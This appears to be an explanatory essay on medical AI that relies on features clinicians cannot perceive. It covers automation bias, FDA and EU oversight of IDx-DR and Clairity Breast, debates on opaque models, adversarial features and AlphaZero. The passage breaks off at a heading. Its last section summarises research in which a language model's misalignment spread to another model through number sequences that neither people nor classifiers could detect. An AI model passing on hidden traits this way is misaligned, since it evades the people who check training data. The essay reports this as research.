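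According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists showed "automation neglect", giving the predictions less weight than the evidence warranted.

Clinicians can give an AI's evidence too little weight and still be misled when it is wrong. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by 9, raising the chance to 69%. A radiologist who gives the evidence half its proper weight (on a log scale) multiplies the odds by only 3 and arrives at 43%. That estimate is too low if the AI is reliable, but it is still more than double the original 20% if the AI is wrong about this patient.

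Radiologists' behaviour also changes with time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied more than 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists at a hospital system as it introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the software's positive findings, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Unless the software or the mix of patients changed, they must have been rejecting correct findings at first or accepting wrong ones later. Patient mortality did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but a modest number of errors might not show up in overall mortality. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them, so how much human review protects a patient depends heavily on who reads the scan.

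### Withholding doubtful predictions

Another way to limit the harm is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, again using patients with respiratory failure. When the model withheld a prediction, clinicians saw a message that it "defers to you". The table covers the conditions for which the model's predictions were wrong, plus a few for which the team withheld correct predictions to imitate an imperfect filter.

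| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The model's predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A notice that the model deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without AI. Some may have taken the notice as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

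The filter in the experiment was also unrealistically good, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide what to hide. A real system would have to estimate which predictions are doubtful. A model that has learned a shortcut may be confident exactly when the shortcut is present, and a filter based on its confidence would then show the misleading prediction.

### Explanations that point to known lesions

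Some studies have found that clinicians reading scans do better with AI that marks locations. In 2025, Jessie Gommers and colleagues found that AI support improved radiologists' detection of breast cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the radiologists spent more time looking at the areas the AI had flagged and less at the rest of the breast. This helps when the flags are right, but RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports Gommers's warning that relying too much on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers or unnecessary recalls.

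*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, gave participants a heat map and the AI's yes-or-no decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). These figures combine the effects of the map and the decision, so they do not show whether the map itself helped.

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a BagNet, a model that scores patches of an image, to detect early diabetic eye disease. Other researchers used the same design to predict sex. Djoumessi and colleagues added a penalty in training so that only a few patches would have high scores.

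Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the study, then used different kinds of help to look for the disease in photographs. The team chose the photographs so that the model was right on 75% of them.

| Help given | Accuracy | Accuracy for mild disease | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 seconds |
| Model's prediction and confidence | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 seconds |
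| The same, with boxes around high-scoring patches | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the prediction. The boxes added 2.8 points overall and 11.6 points for mild disease, but chance could explain the differences. The clearest benefit of the boxes was that the ophthalmologists needed about a quarter less time. When the model was wrong, they did not become significantly less accurate, but each task included only 15 such photographs, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

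These boxes marked a familiar kind of feature. In the team's comparison of methods, 94% of the highlighted regions contained a lesion that ophthalmologists had marked, such as a haemorrhage or a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel), compared with 66% for saliency maps from a standard network. Ophthalmologists know what these lesions look like, so they can look inside a box and confirm or reject the finding by eye.

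The same design was much less informative for predicting sex. It showed which areas mattered but not how they differed between the sexes. Djoumessi and colleagues also warn that their model's explanations may be poor when lesions cover large parts of the retina.

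## How regulators decide on models whose basis clinicians cannot review

Clinicians often fail to notice when a model is wrong, and explanations have helped them only a little. Much of the protection for patients therefore has to come from the regulator, which decides what evidence a model needs and which patients it may be used on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised IDx-DR, which looks for lesions that ophthalmologists know, to give answers that no doctor reviews. It has also authorised Clairity Breast, which predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer without pointing to anything in her mammogram, but there a doctor decides what to do with the prediction.

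### IDx-DR

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at a primary care clinic take two photographs of each eye, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and needs to see an eye specialist. It makes the diagnosis "without human oversight", according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*. In April 2018 it became the first such device the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

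The evidence came from a manufacturer-funded trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). Staff who had never photographed an eye before took the photographs after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and OCT scans of the same patients, and three expert readers graded the specialists' photographs without knowing the software's result.

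The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in *IDx-DR* by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, gives results for the 819 patients with usable images. The software caught 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (a sensitivity of 87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, where experts graded the same photographs that the software received. The 87.4% estimate exceeded the 85% target that the company had agreed with the FDA, but its 95% confidence interval started at about 82%, and the statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

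The OCT scans, taken with a second instrument, showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 patients. The expert readers had recognised it in the photographs of only six. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19, but it may have flagged them for other lesions, so this result does not show that it detected swelling the experts could not see.

### The makers' case for known features

IDx-DR has separate detectors for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and fatty deposits, the signs doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy. Its developers trained the detectors on more than a million small patches of retina. Another program combines their outputs into a single answer.

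Abràmoff and his co-authors argue that this makes the system more robust, because if it misses a patient's haemorrhages, it may still find fatty deposits. In a separate test, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras of the same model. The system gave the same answer all ten times for 23 of them and nine times out of ten for the other.

They also expect less racial bias, because a haemorrhage means the same thing in a patient of any race. The trial found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but it was too small to rule one out. If Black patients made up the same share of those with the disease as of the whole group, only about 56 Black patients had the disease, and the trial could easily have missed a ten-point difference in sensitivity.

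A third argument concerns how far someone can check a system without a clinical study, which *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images* (Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) calls "validability". An engineer can test a haemorrhage detector on pictures of haemorrhages, but cannot do the same for a network that has no separate detectors for named features. The paper cites evidence that such networks fail in unexpected ways more often. Abramoff founded the company behind IDx-DR. FDA staff were among the co-authors, though the paper states that it does not represent the agency's views.

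The restriction fixes what each detector is trained to find, but not which features it uses. Most of the detectors are themselves neural networks, so the haemorrhage detector could respond to a texture nobody can see, as long as that texture usually accompanies haemorrhages. But an ophthalmologist can still look at the photograph and say whether there is a haemorrhage. Some of the errors also make sense to a specialist. In younger people, a shiny membrane on the retina can look like fatty deposits, which probably explains why the system raised more false alarms in patients under 65.

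Clinicians see none of this, because IDx-DR returns only its conclusion. Knowing the features helps the developer, the regulator and anyone who later audits the system. Who is liable for a mistake matters more to the patient's doctor. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, an arrangement the review calls exceptional.

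### Clairity Breast

Clairity Breast estimates a woman's chance of being diagnosed with breast cancer within five years of a mammogram. It uses "subtle patterns that may not be visible to the human eye", according to the company announcement in Applied Radiology's *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2025). The FDA authorised it on 30 May 2025 under the name Allix5.

The authorisation order, FDA (2025), also sets the rules for later devices of the same type. The manufacturer must test the device on patients whose data were not used to build it, and compare predicted with actual risk across the full range of scores. It must report results separately by hospital, demographic group and imaging equipment, and show that the output stays stable when the equipment or the patient's position changes. It must also give the FDA a technical description of the algorithm. The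 order does not require the manufacturer to identify the features the model uses or show them to the doctor.

According to the FDA's decision summary in Innolitics' *Allix5*, the main study covered 77,511 past mammograms from 44,112 patients at five American sites that had supplied no training data. The AUC was 0.70, above a goal of 0.64 that the FDA based on conventional risk models such as Tyrer-Cuzick.

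Part of that 0.70 AUC comes from cancers that were already there. For 439 of the mammograms, the radiologist had asked for more tests and a biopsy found cancer within 90 days. Without those mammograms, the AUC was 0.66, which is the more relevant figure because a woman about to have a biopsy does not need a five-year forecast.

| Mammograms from | AUC, all | AUC, without current cancers |
|---|---|---|
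| All patients | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| White patients | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Black patients | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Asian patients | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Hispanic patients | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Patients under 50 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The FDA counted the device's performance in Black patients as a benefit because conventional models were built mostly on White women. But when current cancers are excluded, the AUC for Black patients is slightly below the goal (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.66). Only about 8% of the training mammograms with a recorded race came from Black patients.

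The study also checked calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. Across all patients the match was good. With current cancers excluded, the tenth of mammograms with the highest scores had an average predicted risk of 8.7% and an actual rate of 5.7%. According to the summary, the study did not demonstrate acceptable calibration for patients who were Asian, under 50 or over 65, or who had breast implants. The two age groups alone accounted for more than half of the mammograms. The FDA suggests that small samples may be one reason, which is plausible for patients with implants (21 cancers) but less so for women over 65 (749 cancers).

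### What the doctor is told

The software has no screen of its own and sends a percentage to the hospital's record system. The doctor is meant to consider it only after the radiologist has finished reading the mammogram. The labelling says that the device does not detect cancer or recommend care, and that nobody should base a decision on it alone. It also says that the device works only with images taken directly on two models of Hologic machine. Warnings with the score say that results above 5% may be considerably too high and that the device has not been shown to work in women with implants. For information about the age groups, doctors have to read the performance data in the manual.

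The FDA did not set a threshold for action, but its summary mentions American guidelines that recommend extra screening or prevention above a five-year risk of, for example, 1.7% or 3%. Judging by the average score in each tenth of the study's mammograms, roughly six in ten would exceed the lower figure and about a third the higher one. ScreenTrustMRI, by comparison, flagged 7% of women. Scores near a threshold are also unstable. When the company simulated repeat mammograms by shifting the images and changing their brightness, a patient's score typically varied by 17.5% of its value, or about half a percentage point for a woman at 3%.

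The study shows that the score predicts cancer to some extent, but not that women benefit when doctors act on it. The FDA did not require evidence of that benefit. AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports that patients at a Boston hospital can already request a score at a routine screening appointment.

### The American exemption for reviewable software

US law does care whether a professional can review a program's reasoning, but for a different purpose. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), whose current version dates from 29 January 2026, sets out the agency's non-binding interpretation. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

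1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain other signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

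Any program that analyses a scan fails the first condition, however well it explains its answers. The fourth condition requires that clinicians be able to review the software's logic, but software has to meet it only to be exempt from device regulation. A device that goes through FDA review, as IDx-DR and Clairity Breast did, does not have to meet it.

The guidance gives an example close to Clairity Breast. A program that uses a woman's family history, her earlier mammogram results and her *BRCA1* gene status to suggest extra ultrasound can be exempt, because it works from the radiologist's written findings, which another doctor can read and question. If it analysed the mammogram itself, it would be a device.

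Software can meet the fourth condition without giving a full explanation. The FDA recommends a plain description of the inputs, the general method, the data behind it, the validation results, and anything unusual or missing in the patient's data. Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify, because the doctor would not have time to review the basis for its output.

The guidance may leave a gap because it generally treats the result of an authorised device, used as labelled, as ordinary medical information. A second program could take a Clairity score from the patient's record, compare it with a guideline and suggest an MRI scan. That program might qualify for the exemption even though the doctor could review every step except the one that produced the score.

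### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, know when to distrust or disregard it, and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Medical software counts as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it.

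The EU AI Act as adopted applies Article 14, which requires human oversight, to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to 2 August 2028. The requirement is not yet in force for these devices, so no court has had to decide what it means for a model that relies on features humans cannot perceive.

Interpreting an output correctly could mean knowing what a score stands for or knowing why a patient received it. A doctor using Clairity Breast can know that a score of 4% stands for four cancers among 100 similar women, but nobody can know why a particular woman scored 4%. The article doesn't plainly require that explanation, and it refers to whatever interpretation tools are available. The power to disregard an output is also of little use without a reason to disregard it. An overseer can still monitor results across many patients and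 switch the system off, which may be the only realistic kind of oversight for an autonomous device like IDx-DR.

### Whether tested reliability is enough

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether regulators should accept such models at all. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for acceptance in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019. It can be set out as follows:

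1. Doctors already use treatments whose mechanism nobody understands.
2. What justifies those treatments is evidence that they work.
3. Researchers can gather equally good evidence about a model without knowing which features it uses.
4. Therefore, doctors may use a model with such evidence, even if nobody can explain its output.

Doctors use treatments they don't understand. For example, they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Knowing a drug's mechanism may help suggest which patients it will fail, but London argues that treatments still need to be tested, because many plausible mechanisms in medicine have turned out to be wrong.

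The claim that the evidence can be equally good is easier to challenge. An aspirin tablet is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's input depends on the scanner, its software and the staff. The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals seemed highly accurate until researchers tested it at other hospitals. Drug trials also usually measure whether patients do better, while most studies of models measure only whether predictions are correct. In an example from Abramoff, Cunningham and their co-authors, the FDA cleared a mammogram aid after a study showed high accuracy, but women whose radiologists used it in practice had worse outcomes.

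London can reply that these are reasons for better tests, not for explanations, and he would limit each model to the tasks on which it has been validated. Saliency maps would not have fixed the pneumonia detector, and in experiments they have rarely helped people recognise a shortcut. This is a good reply, but it means regulators need more evidence before they accept a model. The FDA had evidence that Clairity Breast predicts cancer, but none, by the standard of a drug trial, that using it helps patients. The randomised ScreenTrustMRI trial comes closer to meeting that standard.

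Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar view in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2021. They hold that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque model's output if validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and a record of past successes and failures show that the process behind it is reliable. One objection is that a patient cannot learn from a record of average success why she in particular got a high score, so she cannot challenge it. They accept part of this. They think reliability justifies believing the output but not acting on it, so the doctor and patient still have to weigh what to do. That works for a woman deciding whether to have an extra scan, but less well for IDx-DR, which is useful because no specialist has to deliberate.

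Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They argued that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient, because people tend to assume that the model found something sensible in the area a heat map highlights. They recommended thorough validation instead. Critics can point out that validation catches only the failures its test data contain, while an explanation sometimes exposes a fault nobody thought to test for. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that developers may find explanations useful for tracking down faults, but they object to using them as reassurance about decisions for individual patients.

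### The case for interpretable models

In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models whose actual reasoning people can follow instead of adding explanations to opaque models afterwards. She wrote that an added explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model would be the model itself. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, and suggests that nobody should deploy an opaque model where an interpretable one performs as well.

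The evidence on diabetic eye disease supports her view. Djoumessi and colleagues found that their model, which scores small patches of the retina, performed about as well as an ordinary network on their own test images and on ten outside collections. The disease consists of lesions that people can see, so restricting a model to visible evidence barely reduces its performance.

The strongest objection to Rudin concerns cases where the useful information lies in features people have not identified. For example, a large network predicted sex from the retina much better than measurements that researchers could name. If there were a similar gap for a deadly cancer, insisting on an interpretable model would lead to more deaths. Rudin's rule allows an opaque model that is really more accurate, so her supporters can reply that the developer should have to prove that it is. They can also say that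 researchers should try to identify the unknown features, as pathologists did with tumour cells next to fat.

Clairity Breast shows why the burden of proof matters. Its AUC, excluding current cancers, is 0.66, and the goal taken from conventional models was 0.64. A difference of 0.02 might not be worth giving up a questionnaire that the doctor and patient can both read. The FDA points out that patients misremember or omit answers, and a mammogram doesn't depend on their answers. But the main study did not run a conventional model on the same women, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is. A regulator could require that comparison without taking a side in the philosophical dispute.

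Accepting such a model is easier to defend when its answers can be checked quickly. An eye specialist can confirm IDx-DR's answer the same week, but a five-year forecast takes five years to check. *The Eye as a Window to Neurodegeneration*, a 2026 review, makes the same point about models meant to predict dementia from the retina. None of the studies it covers had checked such a model against later dementia in an outside group of patients.

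### Monitoring after approval

A model that passed its tests can get worse later if a manufacturer updates a mammography machine's image processing, a clinic starts to serve older patients, or staff position the breast differently. If the model relied on lesions, a radiologist might notice it marking healthy tissue. If it relies on a feature people cannot perceive, the images look normal and the scores look plausible, so users have no reason to complain. A single fault can also affect far more people than one doctor's bad habit, because a doctor sees at most 30,000 to 40,000 different patients in a career, as Abramoff, Cunningham and their co-authors estimate.

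For this reason, the FDA's order requires the makers of breast cancer risk software to monitor performance in real use, look for the cause of any change, and tell users how well the device currently works. Clairity plans to track changes to the Hologic machines and watch each site's statistics for signs of drift.

Monitoring the scores catches some faults quickly. If an update raised every score by a tenth, the average would go from about 3.0% to 3.3%, and a busy clinic would see this within months. But an update could also destroy part of the feature the model relies on, so that it ranked women less accurately while the average stayed the same. A clinic could detect that only by tracking which women later developed cancer. Reliably detecting a fall in AUC from 0.66 to 0.60 would take about 130 cancers, by a standard calculation. In the FDA's figures, about 2.6% of women without a current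 cancer developed one within five years, or roughly 50 a year among 10,000 women, so a clinic of that size would need about two and a half years. Pooling data from many clinics is faster, but it can hide a fault that affects only one of them.

IDx-DR is much easier to monitor because people can see what it looks for. In the trial, 73% of the patients it flagged had the disease. If specialists at a clinic confirm only half of its referrals, the model may be performing worse there, or the clinic's patients may be healthier than those in the trial. Specialists don't see the patients it clears, but an auditor can have experts re-read a sample of those photographs. Experts could not check a risk score by re-reading mammograms if the score relied on a pattern they cannot see. This may be the best practical argument for known features, and it applies even if the two kinds of model are equally accurate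 when approved.

Using a risk score also changes the outcomes used to check it. Women with high scores may get MRI scans that find cancers that would otherwise go undetected for years, making the score look more accurate than it is. Others may take preventive drugs and avoid cancer, which makes the score look too high. To separate these effects from real drift, the manufacturer needs to know what each woman's doctor did after seeing the score and to compare women who had the same follow-up.

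## Hidden features in photographs, chess and language-model training data

A hospital can rarely find out which feature a medical model used, because nobody can remove all the other features from a scan. Researchers outside medicine have more control. They can build training pictures in which only a hidden pattern indicates the right answer, or give a model a trait and track where it spreads. They have run such experiments with ordinary photographs and lists of numbers. In chess, they have tried to teach people what a program has learned.

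### Photographs with labels that look wrong

In a well-known example, a change too small for people to notice makes a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the alteration changes a predictive feature that people cannot see. Many had at first thought that the networks were fooled because they had memorised noise in their training data.

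A useful feature is robust if it stays useful after someone alters the picture slightly in the most misleading way. Suppose a feature f agrees with the label y on average, so that y · f(x) averages 0.3 across pictures x. If a permitted change to each picture can lower that value by 0.5, the average falls to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong label on average, so it is useful but not robust. A dog's outline is harder to disturb, because a change too small to notice cannot turn it into a cat's.

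To find out whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify photographs, the team did the following:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked another class for it, say "cat".
3. They adjusted the pixels, within a small limit, to lower the network's loss for "cat". This is the same kind of calculation as training, except that it changes the picture and leaves the network alone.
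4. They saved the picture, which still looked like a dog, with the label "cat".
5. They did this for the whole training set and trained a new network on the result.
6. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

In one version, they picked the new label at random. In another, they used a fixed rule that, for example, labeled every dog a cat. The table gives accuracy on normal test photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten equally common classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which has larger pictures.

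| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% under the fixed rule is stronger evidence that the network uses hidden patterns than the higher 63.3% with random labels. When the labels are random, the alterations can leave faint traces of visible features that match the new label, and the researcher Gabriel Goh showed that a network can get a small part of its accuracy from these traces. Under the fixed rule, visible features mislead the network. It has learned from thousands of pictures that things shaped like dogs are cats, so it would get nearly every test photograph wrong if it relied on shape. It must have used the hidden patterns to get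 43.7% right.

This is a reason to take hidden features in medical images seriously, because it shows that a pattern that looks meaningless to people can still hold for new pictures. But the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so these accuracies are like results on new patients from the same hospital. A quirk in how the photographs were collected would also count as a useful feature.

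The team also built pictures containing mainly robust features. For each original photograph, they altered an unrelated one until a network that resists adversarial examples had nearly the same internal values for both. Ordinary training on these altered pictures produced a network that was much harder to fool but less accurate on normal photographs. The lower accuracy suggests that ordinary networks get some of their accuracy from features people cannot see. An overseer who has such features removed from a medical model may have to accept a similar loss.

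Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network. Different networks therefore seem to learn similar hidden features, so a hospital should not treat agreement between two models as two independent opinions.

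Some adversarial examples do not work this way and are instead malfunctions. Another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, constructed some that did not fool other networks, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about normal photographs.

### Real properties or artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that a feature can predict well without being a real property of the thing in the picture. It may be an artefact, a pattern that recording or processing adds. You can use lens flare to work out where the sun was, for example, but the flare forms inside the camera and its shape depends on the lens.

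A feature that people cannot see may still be real rather than an artefact. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain and dark to a person.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called something "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. The emeralds examined so far are equally good evidence that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue, yet everyone expects emeralds to stay green. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors make predictions. That is some reason to trust familiar categories, but Buckner points out that it is no reason to reject unfamiliar ones, particularly in fields such as protein folding, which evolution didn't prepare people for. Reading CT scans is arguably another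 example.

Buckner proposes three ways to tell artefacts from real features. One is to trace where artefacts come from. Engineers did this with the checkerboard patterns in early AI-generated images, then changed the processing step responsible. Another is triangulation, which means asking the same question by several methods and trusting an answer more if they agree. The third is intervention, which means changing a feature to see whether the thing it predicts changes too. While living in Germany, Buckner had migraine auras only when he cycled through one forest, probably because of the flickering sunlight. The auras perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but stopping them with medication would not have changed the forest.

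Intervention is too strict a test for diagnosis. Fever is a good sign of infection, even though lowering the fever doesn't cure the infection. Buckner accepts that some sciences may have to rely on weaker evidence. Triangulation, which checks whether different methods agree, is more useful to a hospital, especially when the methods record the patient differently, as retinal photographs and OCT scans do. Agreement between several network designs on the same photographs is weaker evidence, because any artefact in the photographs would reach all of them.

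Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on what people want to know. The traces that a hospital's image processing leaves in an X-ray are reliable evidence of which hospital produced it, but the same traces are a shortcut for a model that is meant to detect pneumonia.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) in effect applied triangulation to the photograph result by varying how the networks learned. Ilyas and colleagues had used supervised learning, in which every picture comes with a label. The later paper found the non-robust features much less useful in self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from pictures without labels. It concludes that they are closer to shortcuts tied to one way of training. The accuracies in the table still stand, but a feature that works on new pictures may owe part of its usefulness to how the network learned. Good predictions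 therefore do not establish that a medical model has found something in the tissue.

### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

A chess program and a grandmaster have the same information about the position on the board. If the program knows something about it that the grandmaster does not, the difference lies in which arrangements of pieces matter, and people might be able to learn that. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such knowledge and teach it in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023). AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search then explores how the game might continue.

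The team began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. An idea that separates them is likely to be one the program learned late. For each position, the team compared the continuation that the search chose with worse ones that it rejected. The network represents every position as a long list of internal values, z. The team looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

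v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step of the continuations. Here v · z means multiplying each internal value by its weight and adding up the results. If the chosen line has values of 2, 5 and 1 and the rejected line has 2, 3 and 4, weights of 0, 1 and 0 give 5 against 3. Many lists of weights will usually work, so the team took the one with the smallest total size, which sets most weights to zero. Each such list is a candidate concept, something AlphaZero's preferred plan increases. The team reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids.

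Many candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training it instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

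The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with games between human players. The team found the main patterns of variation in the network's internal values for each set of games. They kept a concept only if, however many patterns they used, those from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more closely than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than two in a hundred candidates passed both filters. The filter measures human knowledge only indirectly, since a grandmaster could understand an idea that rarely appears in human games.

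Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, and no two grandmasters shared a concept. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided. Then they studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, without being told what the concepts were or which puzzles shared one. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

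| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 points |

(The article gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, but the counts give 9.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The benefit of this detour becomes visible only several moves later. Because the pawn's advance weakened Black's king, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

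All four players improved, but the study supports only a modest conclusion. If the puzzles were independent, chance would produce a gain of at least 22 points about once in 50 such studies. They were not fully independent, because several shared a concept or a player. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. By the usual formula, eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with a standard error of 0.3, the gain would probably not be due to chance.

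It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. The test of the program's early version included a comparison with random positions, but the test of the grandmasters did not. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general, though they think this less likely in people who search for such moves professionally. Researchers could check by having another group of grandmasters study AlphaZero puzzles that illustrate other concepts and then take the same test. The ophthalmologists who learned to tell men's retinas from women's also had no comparison group.

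Broader evidence that people can learn from a program comes from Go, a board game in which DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo beat the best players. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human play improved after AlphaGo as players moved away from traditional strategies. The study covers far more than four players, but it compares play before and after AlphaGo, so it is hard to tell whether players understood new ideas, memorised good moves or practised more.

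Some of what a strong chess program learns may be harder to teach. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. Schut and colleagues taught only concepts that had passed a demanding filter for teachability, so their success is weak evidence about whether people could learn the concepts they discarded.

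The most useful part of the chess study for medicine may be that nobody had to name the concepts. The researchers found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common, and the players had only examples to learn from. A hospital could try the same when nobody knows what a model's scores are based on, by showing radiologists many scans that the model scored high or low and then testing them on new ones. This could work for an overlooked pattern like tumour cells next to fat, but not for a texture too faint for the eye to see. Feedback would also be slower than in chess, where a strong program can evaluate a move in seconds. A radiologist who thinks she has learned to recognise an early cancer may have to wait years to find out whether she is right.

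### A preference carried by numbers

The grandmasters learned from examples they could study and discuss, but a language model, a network trained to continue text, can acquire a trait from examples in which people find no sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They started with two copies of the same model and gave one, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls. In the simplest version, they did this just by placing an instruction before every conversation. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers. They then trained the other copy, the student, on thousands of these sequences, without the instruction.

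When asked for its favourite animal, an untrained copy named the owl about 12% of the time, while the student did so about 60% of the time. Students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher showed no such change. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher could become misaligned too, for example by giving harmful advice.

The team could not reliably detect the trait in the data. They found nothing by reading the sequences, and language models asked to classify the data by trait also failed. A model given many of the sequences in its prompt, but not trained on them, did not recognise the preference either.

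The trait generally passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same starting model. This is evidence against a hidden message about owls that any capable reader could decode. It also differs from the case of the altered photographs, where several network designs could learn the patterns. By Buckner's test of triangulation, the signal in the numbers looks like an artefact of one model.

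### Why a shared starting point matters

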